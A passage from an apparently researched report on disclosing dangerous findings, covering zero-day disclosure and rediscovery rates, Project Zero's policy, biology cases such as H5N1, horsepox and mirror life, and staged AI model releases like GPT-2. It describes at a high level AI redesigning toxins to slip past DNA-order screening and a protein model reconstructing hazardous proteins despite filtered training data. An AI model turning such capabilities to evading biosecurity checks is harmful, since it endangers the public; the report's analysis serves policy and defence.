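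Bilge and Dumitras had far more data, drawn from 11 million Windows computers whose owners ran Symantec's antivirus software and had agreed to share a list of the programs they downloaded. Once Symantec could recognise a malicious file, the researchers could search the old records for its first appearance. If the file appeared before anyone disclosed the flaw it exploited, they had found a zero-day attack.

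"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study of data from 11 million computers, found zero-day attacks on 18 flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2011, including 11 flaws with no previously reported zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one lasted 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Criminals also took up newly published flaws that they had not been using, and 42% of those they eventually exploited came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

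The largest increases are probably real, but the exact multiples are unreliable. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so some of the jump may come from the change of measure. Some flaws may also have become public because attacks were already spreading, and those attacks might have grown anyway. The method missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about, partly because it could not trace attacks hidden in documents.

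These figures support both sides of the argument over disclosure. Publication turned a few attacks into a great many, but secrecy had left the early victims without a fix for most of a year. Counting attacks doesn't settle which was worse, because a zero-day attack on a carefully chosen company may do more damage than thousands of attempts on home computers.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compares full and limited disclosure more directly. They analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. In an article for the LSE business blog, they report that attacks started and ended sooner after full disclosure, and that the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies. They infer that firms protected themselves faster when the details were public, which led attackers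 to move on.

But the same number of attacks can do more damage when more computers lack the fix. If 1,000 attacks come while 60% of computers lack it, about 600 will reach a vulnerable computer, compared with about 200 if only 20% lack it. The people who found the flaws also chose how to disclose each one, and they may have chosen full disclosure more often when the software's maker was ignoring them or attacks had already begun. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to keep up.

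### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Keeping a software flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it. Two groups of researchers estimated in 2017 how often this happens, and one estimate was more than twice the other.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of these flaws, 12.7% had been reported by at least two parties. The figure was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, and over 60% of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the first report.

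These figures are revised. The original version counted some automatic reports from Google's own testing software, and some repeat reports from one person, as Chrome duplicates. Removing them, along with similar errors for Firefox, lowered both products' rates by about three percentage points. Herr and colleagues had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-day flaws detected in use each year. They removed that thought experiment from the revision, so it should no longer be quoted.

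Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied secret flaws instead. Their employer, the RAND Corporation, obtained records of more than 200 flaws that a group of professional hackers (pseudonym BUSBY) had turned into working attacks between 2002 and 2016. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over all 14 years it was 40%. Attacks remained secret for 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

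One reason for the gap is that the groups counted different events. Herr and colleagues could see private reports to the maker, whereas Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only when the flaw became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept it secret, RAND's figures would not include it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that people who object to government secrecy worry most about this kind of rediscovery. The security blogger hboeck argues that nobody can know the true rate without seeing every group's secret flaws. That is right, so 5.76% is an estimate of how often flaws become public rather than how often someone else finds them.

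The flaws also differed. Many people use similar tools to search popular browsers for flaws, often hoping for a reward, so they tend to find the same ones. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who want flaws to use in attacks look for different ones and use different methods.

RAND's 5.76% is an annual rate, while Herr and colleagues' 12.7% is the share of reported flaws that someone reported again. Few people will report a flaw again once the maker has fixed it, so the 12.7% leaves out rediscoveries that would have come later.

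Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. An earlier study, which Herr and colleagues cite, put the rediscovery rate for Microsoft products between 2002 and 2004 at just under 8%. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools from the US National Security Agency that exploited five serious flaws. Other people had already been caught using one of the five, which gives a rate of 20%, but from a very small sample. Rediscoveries can also come in clusters. Two teams found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

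### What silence is worth over 90 days and five years

Suppose that other people find a share *r* of secret flaws each year, at a steady pace. The chance that someone else has found a particular flaw within *t* years is then

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

The table also shows the average exposure, meaning how long someone else knows about the flaw during the period of silence. It uses both 2017 estimates and two higher, hypothetical rates, and treats Herr and colleagues' figure as if it were annual.

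| Annual rediscovery rate | Chance within 90 days | Average exposure in 90 days | Chance within five years | Average exposure in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76% (Ablon and Bogart) | 1.5% | 0.7 days | 26% | 8 months |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 3.3% | 1.5 days | 49% | 16 months |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 16% | 7 days | 97% | 43 months |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 43% | 21 days | Nearly 100% | 55 months |

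Publishing the flaw immediately might pressure the company into producing a fix in 30 days, instead of the full 90 it would take after a private report. But users would be exposed for all 30 days, because attackers would know about the flaw from the start. A private report would expose them for a day or two at the 2017 rates, and for 21 days even if others find 90% of flaws each year. Ninety days of silence is therefore better for users, provided the company uses the time to write a fix.

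Five years of silence is much harder to defend. If the finder never tells the maker, the wait doesn't end in a fix, and at the 2017 rates users have been exposed for an average of 8 to 16 months. A spy agency may accept that risk because it wants to use the flaw itself, but a company that says it is keeping quiet to protect the public can't give that reason.

The trade-off also changes if criminals already have the flaw, as they did in the cases Bilge and Dumitras found. A private report then leaves victims exposed for all 90 days. At a rediscovery rate of 12.7%, immediate publication gives fewer days of exposure if there is more than about a 32% chance that criminals already have the flaw. The true threshold is higher, since publication tells every attacker about the flaw. But if the finder sees signs of an attack, there is a strong case for a much shorter deadline.

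The steady pace assumed in the table is a simplification. Someone else also reported 21.9% of the Android flaws, and over 60% of those repeat reports came within the first month. That is roughly 13% of the flaws in one month, far more than the table implies for 90 days.

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Project Zero has been testing a policy between silence and publication. Since 29 July 2025, it has announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker, according to team member Willis (2025). The announcement names the maker and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. The technical details stay secret for as long as before.

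The main aim is to warn companies that build products from other companies' parts. For example, the maker of a phone's graphics chip may fix a flaw in the chip's software, but phone owners stay unprotected until the phone's manufacturer includes the fix in an update. A manufacturer that knows the flaw exists can ask the chip maker about it.

One objection is that the announcement is an attention hazard because it tells attackers where to look. Willis answers that it is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and that everyone already expects complicated software to have flaws. This is convincing for software the size of Windows, where an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing about one more flaw. It is less convincing for a small program that reads one type of image, because there is much less code to search. Several announcements about the same small component would also suggest that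 it is worth searching.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, has different worries. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), he wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the trial. An announcement that doesn't say how serious a flaw is could cause needless panic, and Google benefits when customers lose confidence in its competitors' products.

On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public list of these announcements, *Reporting Transparency*, contained 107 flaws reported that year.

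| Status on 3 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Closed within 90 days | 54 |
| Closed after more than 90 days | 3 |
| Still open after the deadline | 6 |
| Still open before the deadline | 44 |

The median time to close a flaw was 42 days, though this will rise if many of the flaws still open take longer. Five of the six overdue flaws were in Android or in Google's Pixel phones. Google may still gain from publicising other companies' flaws, but it also publishes its own delays.

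The list is much less useful for judging whether the trial is achieving its aim. The date when the first known user's device received the fix is listed as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed flaws. In the other 11 cases, the device got the fix on the day the maker finished it. These flaws were in products such as Windows and Oracle's VirtualBox, which users get straight from the maker, unlike the products that prompted the trial. The list doesn't record attacks either, so it can't show whether the announcements have helped anyone find a flaw.

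### How AI changes the calculation

When the 2017 estimates were made, people did most of the searching for flaws, with help from fairly simple testing tools. AI models can now find flaws and write working attacks. The disclosure trial also includes Big Sleep, Google's AI system that searches for flaws, which has a separate public list.

Project Zero's list of its own reports has 36 flaws from the first six months of 2026 and 71 from the next four, so the monthly rate roughly tripled. AI may not explain all of the increase, since the list doesn't record how the team found each flaw. Of the 71 flaws, 43 were in Apple software, mostly in code that handles images, so the team may have found a particularly weak area.

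If AI helps everyone search faster, rediscovery will become more common. AI may also make people's searches more alike, since two people who give the same model the same program may well find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart thought the rediscovery rate they found was low partly because researchers who keep flaws secret used different methods from those who publish them. For flaws found by AI, the higher estimate from Herr and colleagues is therefore a better starting point than Ablon and Bogart's, though it is probably still too low.

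An AI lab with an unreleased model may be the only one able to find certain flaws, but only until others have a comparable model. The lab can use that time to get the flaws fixed. This was the purpose of Project Glasswing (described in a later section), Anthropic's 2026 programme giving selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. If the lab tells nobody who can fix the flaws, it wastes that time.

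AI also shortens the time between learning of a flaw and attacking it. BUSBY's human experts needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports that by August 2026 attackers had targeted American water systems with a script apparently written by AI. It also reports an open letter in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations warned that only months remained to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The companies behind the letter know the technology well, and some also sell defences against it, but the letter doesn't measure how quickly attackers now work.

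The effect of faster attacks depends on how often a product receives updates. A separate RAND report found that minor updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as factories and power plants. Suppose someone publishes a flaw at a random point between two updates, the next update contains the fix, and every user installs it immediately.

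| Time attackers need | Average exposure of phones | Average exposure of industrial systems |
|---|---|---|
| 22 days | None | 68 days |
| 1 day | 9 days | 88 days |

Faster attacks would make industrial systems somewhat less safe, but they were already exposed for months. Phone users would lose more in relative terms, because quick updates used to protect them completely. Actual exposure lasts longer in both cases, because many people don't install updates immediately.

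More rediscovery is a reason to shorten disclosure deadlines, but slow fixes are a reason to lengthen them. To keep the chance of rediscovery below 5%, a finder can stay silent for about 138 days if the annual rediscovery rate is 12.7%, but only 27 days if it is 50% and eight days if it is 90%. Only 17 of the 57 closed flaws on Google's list were fixed within 27 days. If Project Zero had used a 27-day deadline and the makers had worked no faster, it would have published the other 40 before they had a fix.

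AI could cause a constant flood of new flaw reports. This is also a reason to give software makers more time, or at least to avoid publishing many unfixed flaws together, because Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had its largest effect in busy periods.

The best solution is for makers to write fixes faster, and AI may also help with that. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports the open letter's claim that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years. Some makers are already quick. The developers of FreeType, a free program for displaying fonts, closed all four of its flaws on Google's list within four days, while Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took 84 to 101 days to close its four. A single deadline suits neither of them well, but Google Project Zero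 was still giving every maker 90 days at the end of October 2026.

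## Biology: cases of publication, redaction and restricted access

Project Zero's 90-day deadline makes sense because software makers can usually write a fix in that time. Biologists who find a way to make a virus more dangerous rarely have a quick fix, because a new vaccine or drug can take years to develop, test and manufacture. Nobody can recall a genetic sequence after publication, and it stays useful to an attacker for as long as people remain vulnerable to the virus.

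A long silence also gives other people more time to make the same discovery. If biologists rediscovered each other's results at the yearly rates that the two 2017 studies suggest for software flaws, someone else would find a secret result within ten years in 45% to 74% of cases. The real rates in biology could be much higher or lower. Still, if a finder plans to stay silent until there is a vaccine, someone else may make the discovery first.

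Information is a smaller part of what an attacker needs in biology than in computer security. A criminal with working attack code can use it at once, while someone with a paper about a virus still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Governments can therefore also intervene at other points, such as the companies that make DNA to order.

The table compares five cases in which scientists or officials made different choices.

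| Case | Choice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | An advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details | The board reversed itself and both papers appeared in full |
| New botulinum toxin, 2013 | The discoverers published but withheld the gene sequence | Later tests showed that existing antitoxins work, though less well |
| Synthetic horsepox virus, 2018 | The researchers published their full method | Experts disagreed about how much it would help someone make smallpox |
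| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists warned the public before anyone could make it | The US government barred federal funding for creating it |
| AI-redesigned toxins, 2025 | The researchers arranged a fix, then published and put sensitive data under tiered access | *Science* accepted the arrangement, its first of this kind |

No known attack was based on any of this work, so the cases can't show which choice prevented the most harm. They are better evidence of which choices were practical and how much attention each one drew.

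### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams with US government funding altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*.

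The publicity began before anyone tried to suppress the work. Fouchier presented it at a conference in Malta that September. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid", its success "very bad news", and the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Press coverage was enormous, and more headlines followed when reporters learned that he meant to publish the details.

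The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that people could misuse, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either in full. It advised that the journals could print the findings if they left out the information needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was the risk of deliberate misuse, which it thought outweighed benefits such as better vaccines and monitoring of wild birds for dangerous mutations. It worried less, at least at first, about accidents in other laboratories that repeated the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to stop publication or require changes.

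Under the board's plan, authorised researchers would get the full papers. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* gives March 2012 as the planned publication date for the redacted versions. In January 2012, flu researchers declared a 60-day pause in this kind of research, which they later extended to about a year.

After a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the board to look at revised manuscripts. On 30 March the board reversed its decision, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

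The board dropped its recommendation to redact the research after deciding that the work was less dangerous than it first appeared. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". The board had recommended a form of tiered access, in which the missing details would go to the people who needed them, but there was no good international system for sending them and no agency was willing to run one.

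The request for redaction may well have backfired, although Fouchier's remarks make it hard to tell how much attention it added. It prolonged the story for months and signalled that government advisers thought the papers could help someone make a weapon. Anyone who wanted the details got them after a short delay. A third of the board's voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper in full, so the reversal doesn't show that the board's members had all been wrong to worry. Two years later, Ehrlich (2014) wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

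### A toxin with its sequence withheld

Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, but doctors can treat the poisoning with antitoxins, which contain neutralising antibodies. In 2013 researchers in California reported that a toxin from a baby with botulism seemed to resist every antitoxin they tried, including one the US Army had developed against all seven known types. They named it type H, the first new type in about four decades, and withheld its gene sequence because there appeared to be no treatment.

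The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types, A and F. The first researchers had tried to neutralise it with up to 595 parts of antitoxin to one of toxin, without success. According to *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, a second group later succeeded with a mixture of existing antitoxins against types A and B, at ratios between 20 to 1 and 200 to 1.

The original concern still had some basis. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the dispute, notes that existing antitoxins are between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against this toxin than against the standard ones. The toxin was treatable, but a hospital might have needed much more antitoxin.

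Withholding the sequence was sensible when the discoverers knew so little, because they could release it later if the toxin proved treatable, but could not take it back if they published it and the toxin proved untreatable. They also chose to withhold it themselves, so the press had no silenced scientist to defend, as it could have had with H5N1.

But withholding a result can prolong a false alarm by preventing others from checking the claim that justified the secrecy. Other laboratories need the sequence, or a sample of the bacterium, to check whether a toxin is as dangerous as its discoverers think. A finder who withholds a result should therefore quickly give it to a few people who can test it.

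### The horsepox paper

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by researchers at the University of Alberta who had built an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, using the sequence of a virus taken from a Mongolian horse in 1976. Horsepox is related to smallpox, which killed huge numbers of people before vaccination eradicated it. The only known stocks of the smallpox virus are in secure laboratories in Russia and the United States.

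Later that year, two of the researchers defended their decision to publish. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, accepted that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to make smallpox. They argued that synthetic biology had already weakened the protection of locking up the remaining smallpox stocks, since other scientists had rebuilt the polio virus years earlier.

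Their critics thought the paper had still made the task easier. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on a WHO committee on smallpox research, who found things in the paper "that I wouldn't know how to do". Endy is only one expert, but his remark suggests that the paper could help some people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", meaning people with enough skill to use a method but not to invent it.

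Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, saw no major change in the likelihood that someone would recreate smallpox, though he was partly defending his own decision as academic editor of the horsepox paper. Other virologists agreed that the work was not a major technical advance. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* objects that it was still unwise to put the full instructions in one place. This is a good objection, because collecting scattered methods and explaining how to overcome the difficulties saves a reader time even if each method is already public.

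A small increase in risk might be acceptable if the work had a large benefit. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a US company, had provided modest funding because it hoped to use horsepox as a safer smallpox vaccine. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found that the scientific case for this was weak and the business case even weaker. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) used the controversy to examine how hard it is to forecast either the risks or the benefits of a discovery. That difficulty is a reason for caution about irreversible steps. The team could have announced the synthesis and published its vaccine research while sharing the detailed method only with vetted laboratories. This would still have revealed that the synthesis was possible, but repeating it would have taken more work.

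### Did warnings draw al-Qaeda to biological weapons?

Redaction does little about an attention hazard. The best-known evidence for such a hazard is a 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the enemy's warnings had drawn his group's attention to biological weapons. Those warnings had also made the weapons sound easy to produce, "simply with easily available materials".

Pita and Gunaratna suggest in their article for the Combating Terrorism Center that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

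Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to invent this. But his message doesn't show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored weapons of mass destruction. It had set up a committee on them by the early 1990s, and Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced the group's interest to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used the nerve agent sarin. Harmouch (2026) attributes its weapons programmes to a long-standing ambition. These accounts are compatible with al-Zawahiri's if al-Qaeda already wanted such weapons and the warnings directed its attention to biological ones.

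The message is therefore reasonable evidence that warnings can influence which weapon a determined group tries to make, but much weaker evidence that they can turn harmless people into attackers. It is also a single document, which became public because a journalist in Kabul bought two computers the seller said were stolen. Nobody knows how many other groups heard the same warnings and did nothing.

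Attention to biological weapons did not enable al-Qaeda to act, because the group had plenty to read but lacked materials and qualified people. The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him. His successor had to abandon the laboratory when American-led forces attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, and an Indonesian scientist later refused to help restart the work.

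Aum Shinrikyo had more money and real scientific knowledge, but it also failed to build true weapons of mass destruction (CTC Sentinel, 2026). Its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 used a harmless vaccine strain. An exaggerated warning might even lead terrorists to waste time on a weapon they can't make, but officials would be reckless to rely on that, since the next group might have better scientists.

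### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the dangers of "mirror life", which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules can have two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things generally use only one form of each, and mirror life would use the opposite one. If someone built a mirror bacterium, it might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and natural predators might not control it.

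The idea of mirror life was hardly secret when the scientists raised the matter publicly. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, dates the first scientific warnings to 1992 and notes that the EU, the United States and China had all funded projects on mirror life, some as recently as 2019. The scientists could have raised the matter privately to avoid giving anyone the idea, but the people most likely to create mirror life by accident or out of curiosity worked in many countries, and a private warning might have missed some of them.

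Those who warned about mirror life also had time for a public debate. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years. The warning concerned something that even the best laboratories could not yet make, whereas Cohen had told a television audience about a weapon that already existed and made it sound simple. The main audience for the mirror-life warning could also respond by choosing different research.

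The warning attracted a lot of attention. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes how the international scientific community took up the subject. According to Ireland, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned in late 2025 that other kinds of research might make mirror life easier to create, and the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create it was growing. In July 2026 the US government banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

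Ireland found no known projects to create mirror life that month, but the warning may not be the reason. Some scientists may have given up earlier because the work was too hard, and a secret project would not have been counted. If the warning did inspire someone malicious, the result might not appear for decades. But so far the known response has been almost entirely defensive, which was the warning's aim.

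Deciding what to restrict is harder than agreeing that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. Scientists make individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may be useful as medicines because they last longer in the body. According to Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, some researchers want to ban or heavily restrict research that could lead to mirror organisms. Restrictions that are too broad could stop useful drug research, while ones that are too narrow might let scientists gradually develop most of the parts needed to make a mirror organism.

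### How the Paraphrase data came under tiered access

Companies that make DNA to order check customers' requests for sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins. Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that they kept their structure but passed these checks, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. They called the work the Paraphrase Project because they used AI to change each protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function.

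This biological risk depended on a flaw in software, so the researchers could handle it much as they would a software vulnerability. Horvitz recounts in *The Paraphrase Project* that they tested the problem and developed fixes with four DNA companies. After the updates, the screening tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that computer models rated most likely to work, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. Some could still get through, and the updates don't help at a company that doesn't screen its orders. The researchers published their results in *Science* in October 2025.

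*Science* had rejected their first submission because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the work, The Tech (2025) reports. Horvitz was not surprised, since replication by people with bad intentions was "the exact same thing we're trying to avoid". The researchers then agreed on a system of tiered access with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. It works as follows:

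1. The researchers sorted their data and code into tiers according to how dangerous they could be. Readers can see the findings in the paper, but not the sensitive material.
2. IBBIS stores the restricted material, with an endowment to help pay for the work.
3. Anyone who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do.
4. Biosecurity experts review the request and decide how much to share with that person.
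5. An approved applicant signs an agreement, which includes confidentiality terms, before receiving the material.
6. IBBIS can release material more widely if it becomes less sensitive, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

This was the first time *Science* had used such a system. It provides an organisation willing to hold the details and decide who should get them, which the H5N1 board lacked. It also partly solves the problem that Wein and Baveja's border-screening research revealed, because experts the authors have never heard of can apply.

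The system still relies on reviewers' judgement, which may favour applicants from famous universities, and on trust that recipients won't leak the data. A journal with hundreds of sensitive papers would also need far more reviewers than this single project does. The arrangement shows that a leading journal will accept restricted data, but it is too early to know how well the restriction will hold over many years.

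### Rules on research and publication in late 2026

The H5N1 board became involved only after the scientists had finished their experiments and written their papers. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, is intended to stop dangerous work earlier by barring federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This covers work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a disease spread more easily, weakening vaccines or recreating an extinct disease. An independent board must review proposals that might fall into this category, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy replaces rules from 2024 and the older policies behind them.

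The policy would probably have stopped the government from funding the H5N1 experiments. The horsepox work also fits the definition, because that virus was extinct, but the ban would not have covered its funding from Tonix. The Paraphrase Project would probably have been allowed too, because the policy exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House is instead setting up a group to monitor developments in AI.

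The policy gives publication only one paragraph and leaves decisions to journals. It suggests that they consider extra review for sensitive manuscripts. If a journal asks authors to identify such work, they must describe the precautions they took and any limits their funding placed on sharing information. A project's risk-reduction plan may also require researchers to alert a journal before submitting a paper. The policy counts an "information hazard" among the possible harms to society, so before an experiment begins, reviewers can consider what an attacker might learn from a paper about it.

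It is better to decide before an experiment starts, when the scientist has no results to withhold or finished paper to lose. But predicting what an experiment will find is harder than reviewing its results. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argues that the broad categories in the federal policy on gain-of-function research could prevent research that the country needs to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy's effects will depend largely on how agencies apply the definitions. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

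A second policy, issued on 5 November 2026, adds a check on turning a published sequence into a physical organism. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders and customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the design but points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Malicious buyers are unlikely to be federal grantees, so the policy will protect best if suppliers choose to screen all their customers.

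### Restricting the data that train biological AI

Some researchers want to extend tiered access from papers to the data that AI models learn from. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes five "Biosecurity Data Levels", which sort pathogen data by how much it could add to a model's dangerous abilities. More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on such data at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering.

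The proposal includes separate rules for newly created data, where controls are most likely to work. A laboratory can still decide who receives its unreleased measurements, but nobody can retrieve every copy of a sequence that has been in public databases for 20 years.

*BioTIER* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for general AI models. Developers would remove a small set of the most dangerous topics from training data and have their models refuse questions about them. Vetted scientists could use models trained on a second, less dangerous set of topics. Keeping the first set small matters because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge as someone trying to make a weapon.

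Removing hazardous data from a model's training set doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the related ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tests of ESM3, a protein design model whose developers had removed sensitive sequences from its training data. Given partial information about known hazardous proteins, ESM3 still reconstructed them in a large share of attempts. Restricting data may therefore work better alongside other measures. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) discuss it together with controls on AI tools and DNA orders.

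These data levels remain proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), which summarizes the law as of 16 November 2026, lists no federal requirement to keep pathogen data out of AI training. One bill it describes would have government scientists develop standards to make certain biological datasets ready for AI models to use. That could speed up medical research, but legislators would first need to decide which pathogen data to leave out.

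## AI models released in stages or to selected users

Developers can restrict access to a finished model as well as to its training data. OpenAI restricted GPT-2, a text generator that now looks primitive, in 2019, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and write working attacks on them, in April 2026. Both companies publicly described what they were withholding, which made rivals and attackers more likely to be interested.

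### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and the model could continue a prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI said it would release only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It knew that some researchers could reproduce its results, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the risks.

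OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The table gives each one's size in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the scores that people gave its text in a Cornell University survey.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

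OpenAI lost its lead before it lifted the restriction. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a similar model over five times as large. That month, two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models published their own full-sized version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that the computing cost about $50,000. The public therefore had a rough equivalent six months into the restriction, three months before OpenAI released the original.

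In a 2024 issue of the newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director during the delay and later worked at Anthropic, suspected that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. The Brown team did present its work as a demonstration that OpenAI's strategy was unsustainable. Another researcher, Connor Leahy, planned to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. But Leahy changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and the developers of Grover followed OpenAI in choosing a staged release. Other laboratories would probably have built something similar to GPT-2 anyway, since it was mostly an enlarged version of OpenAI's previous model.

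Attackers showed less interest. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written any code to do so. OpenAI's technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), attributed these discussions to the media attention, which makes them a small but observed example of an attention hazard.

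The episode can't show whether withholding a dangerous model prevents harm, because GPT-2 was not very dangerous. OpenAI's partners used the nine months to study propaganda and detection, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Nobody knows whether that work protected anyone. The misuses OpenAI originally listed came later than it expected. Clark wrote in 2024 that all of them had since happened, but mostly with far better, easier-to-use systems released much later.

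GPT-2 shows how quickly cheaper computing can make a restriction ineffective. Clark estimated that training such a model cost $250 by 2024. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of beating GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests at about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). A leak can also cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, 12 days later.

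### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

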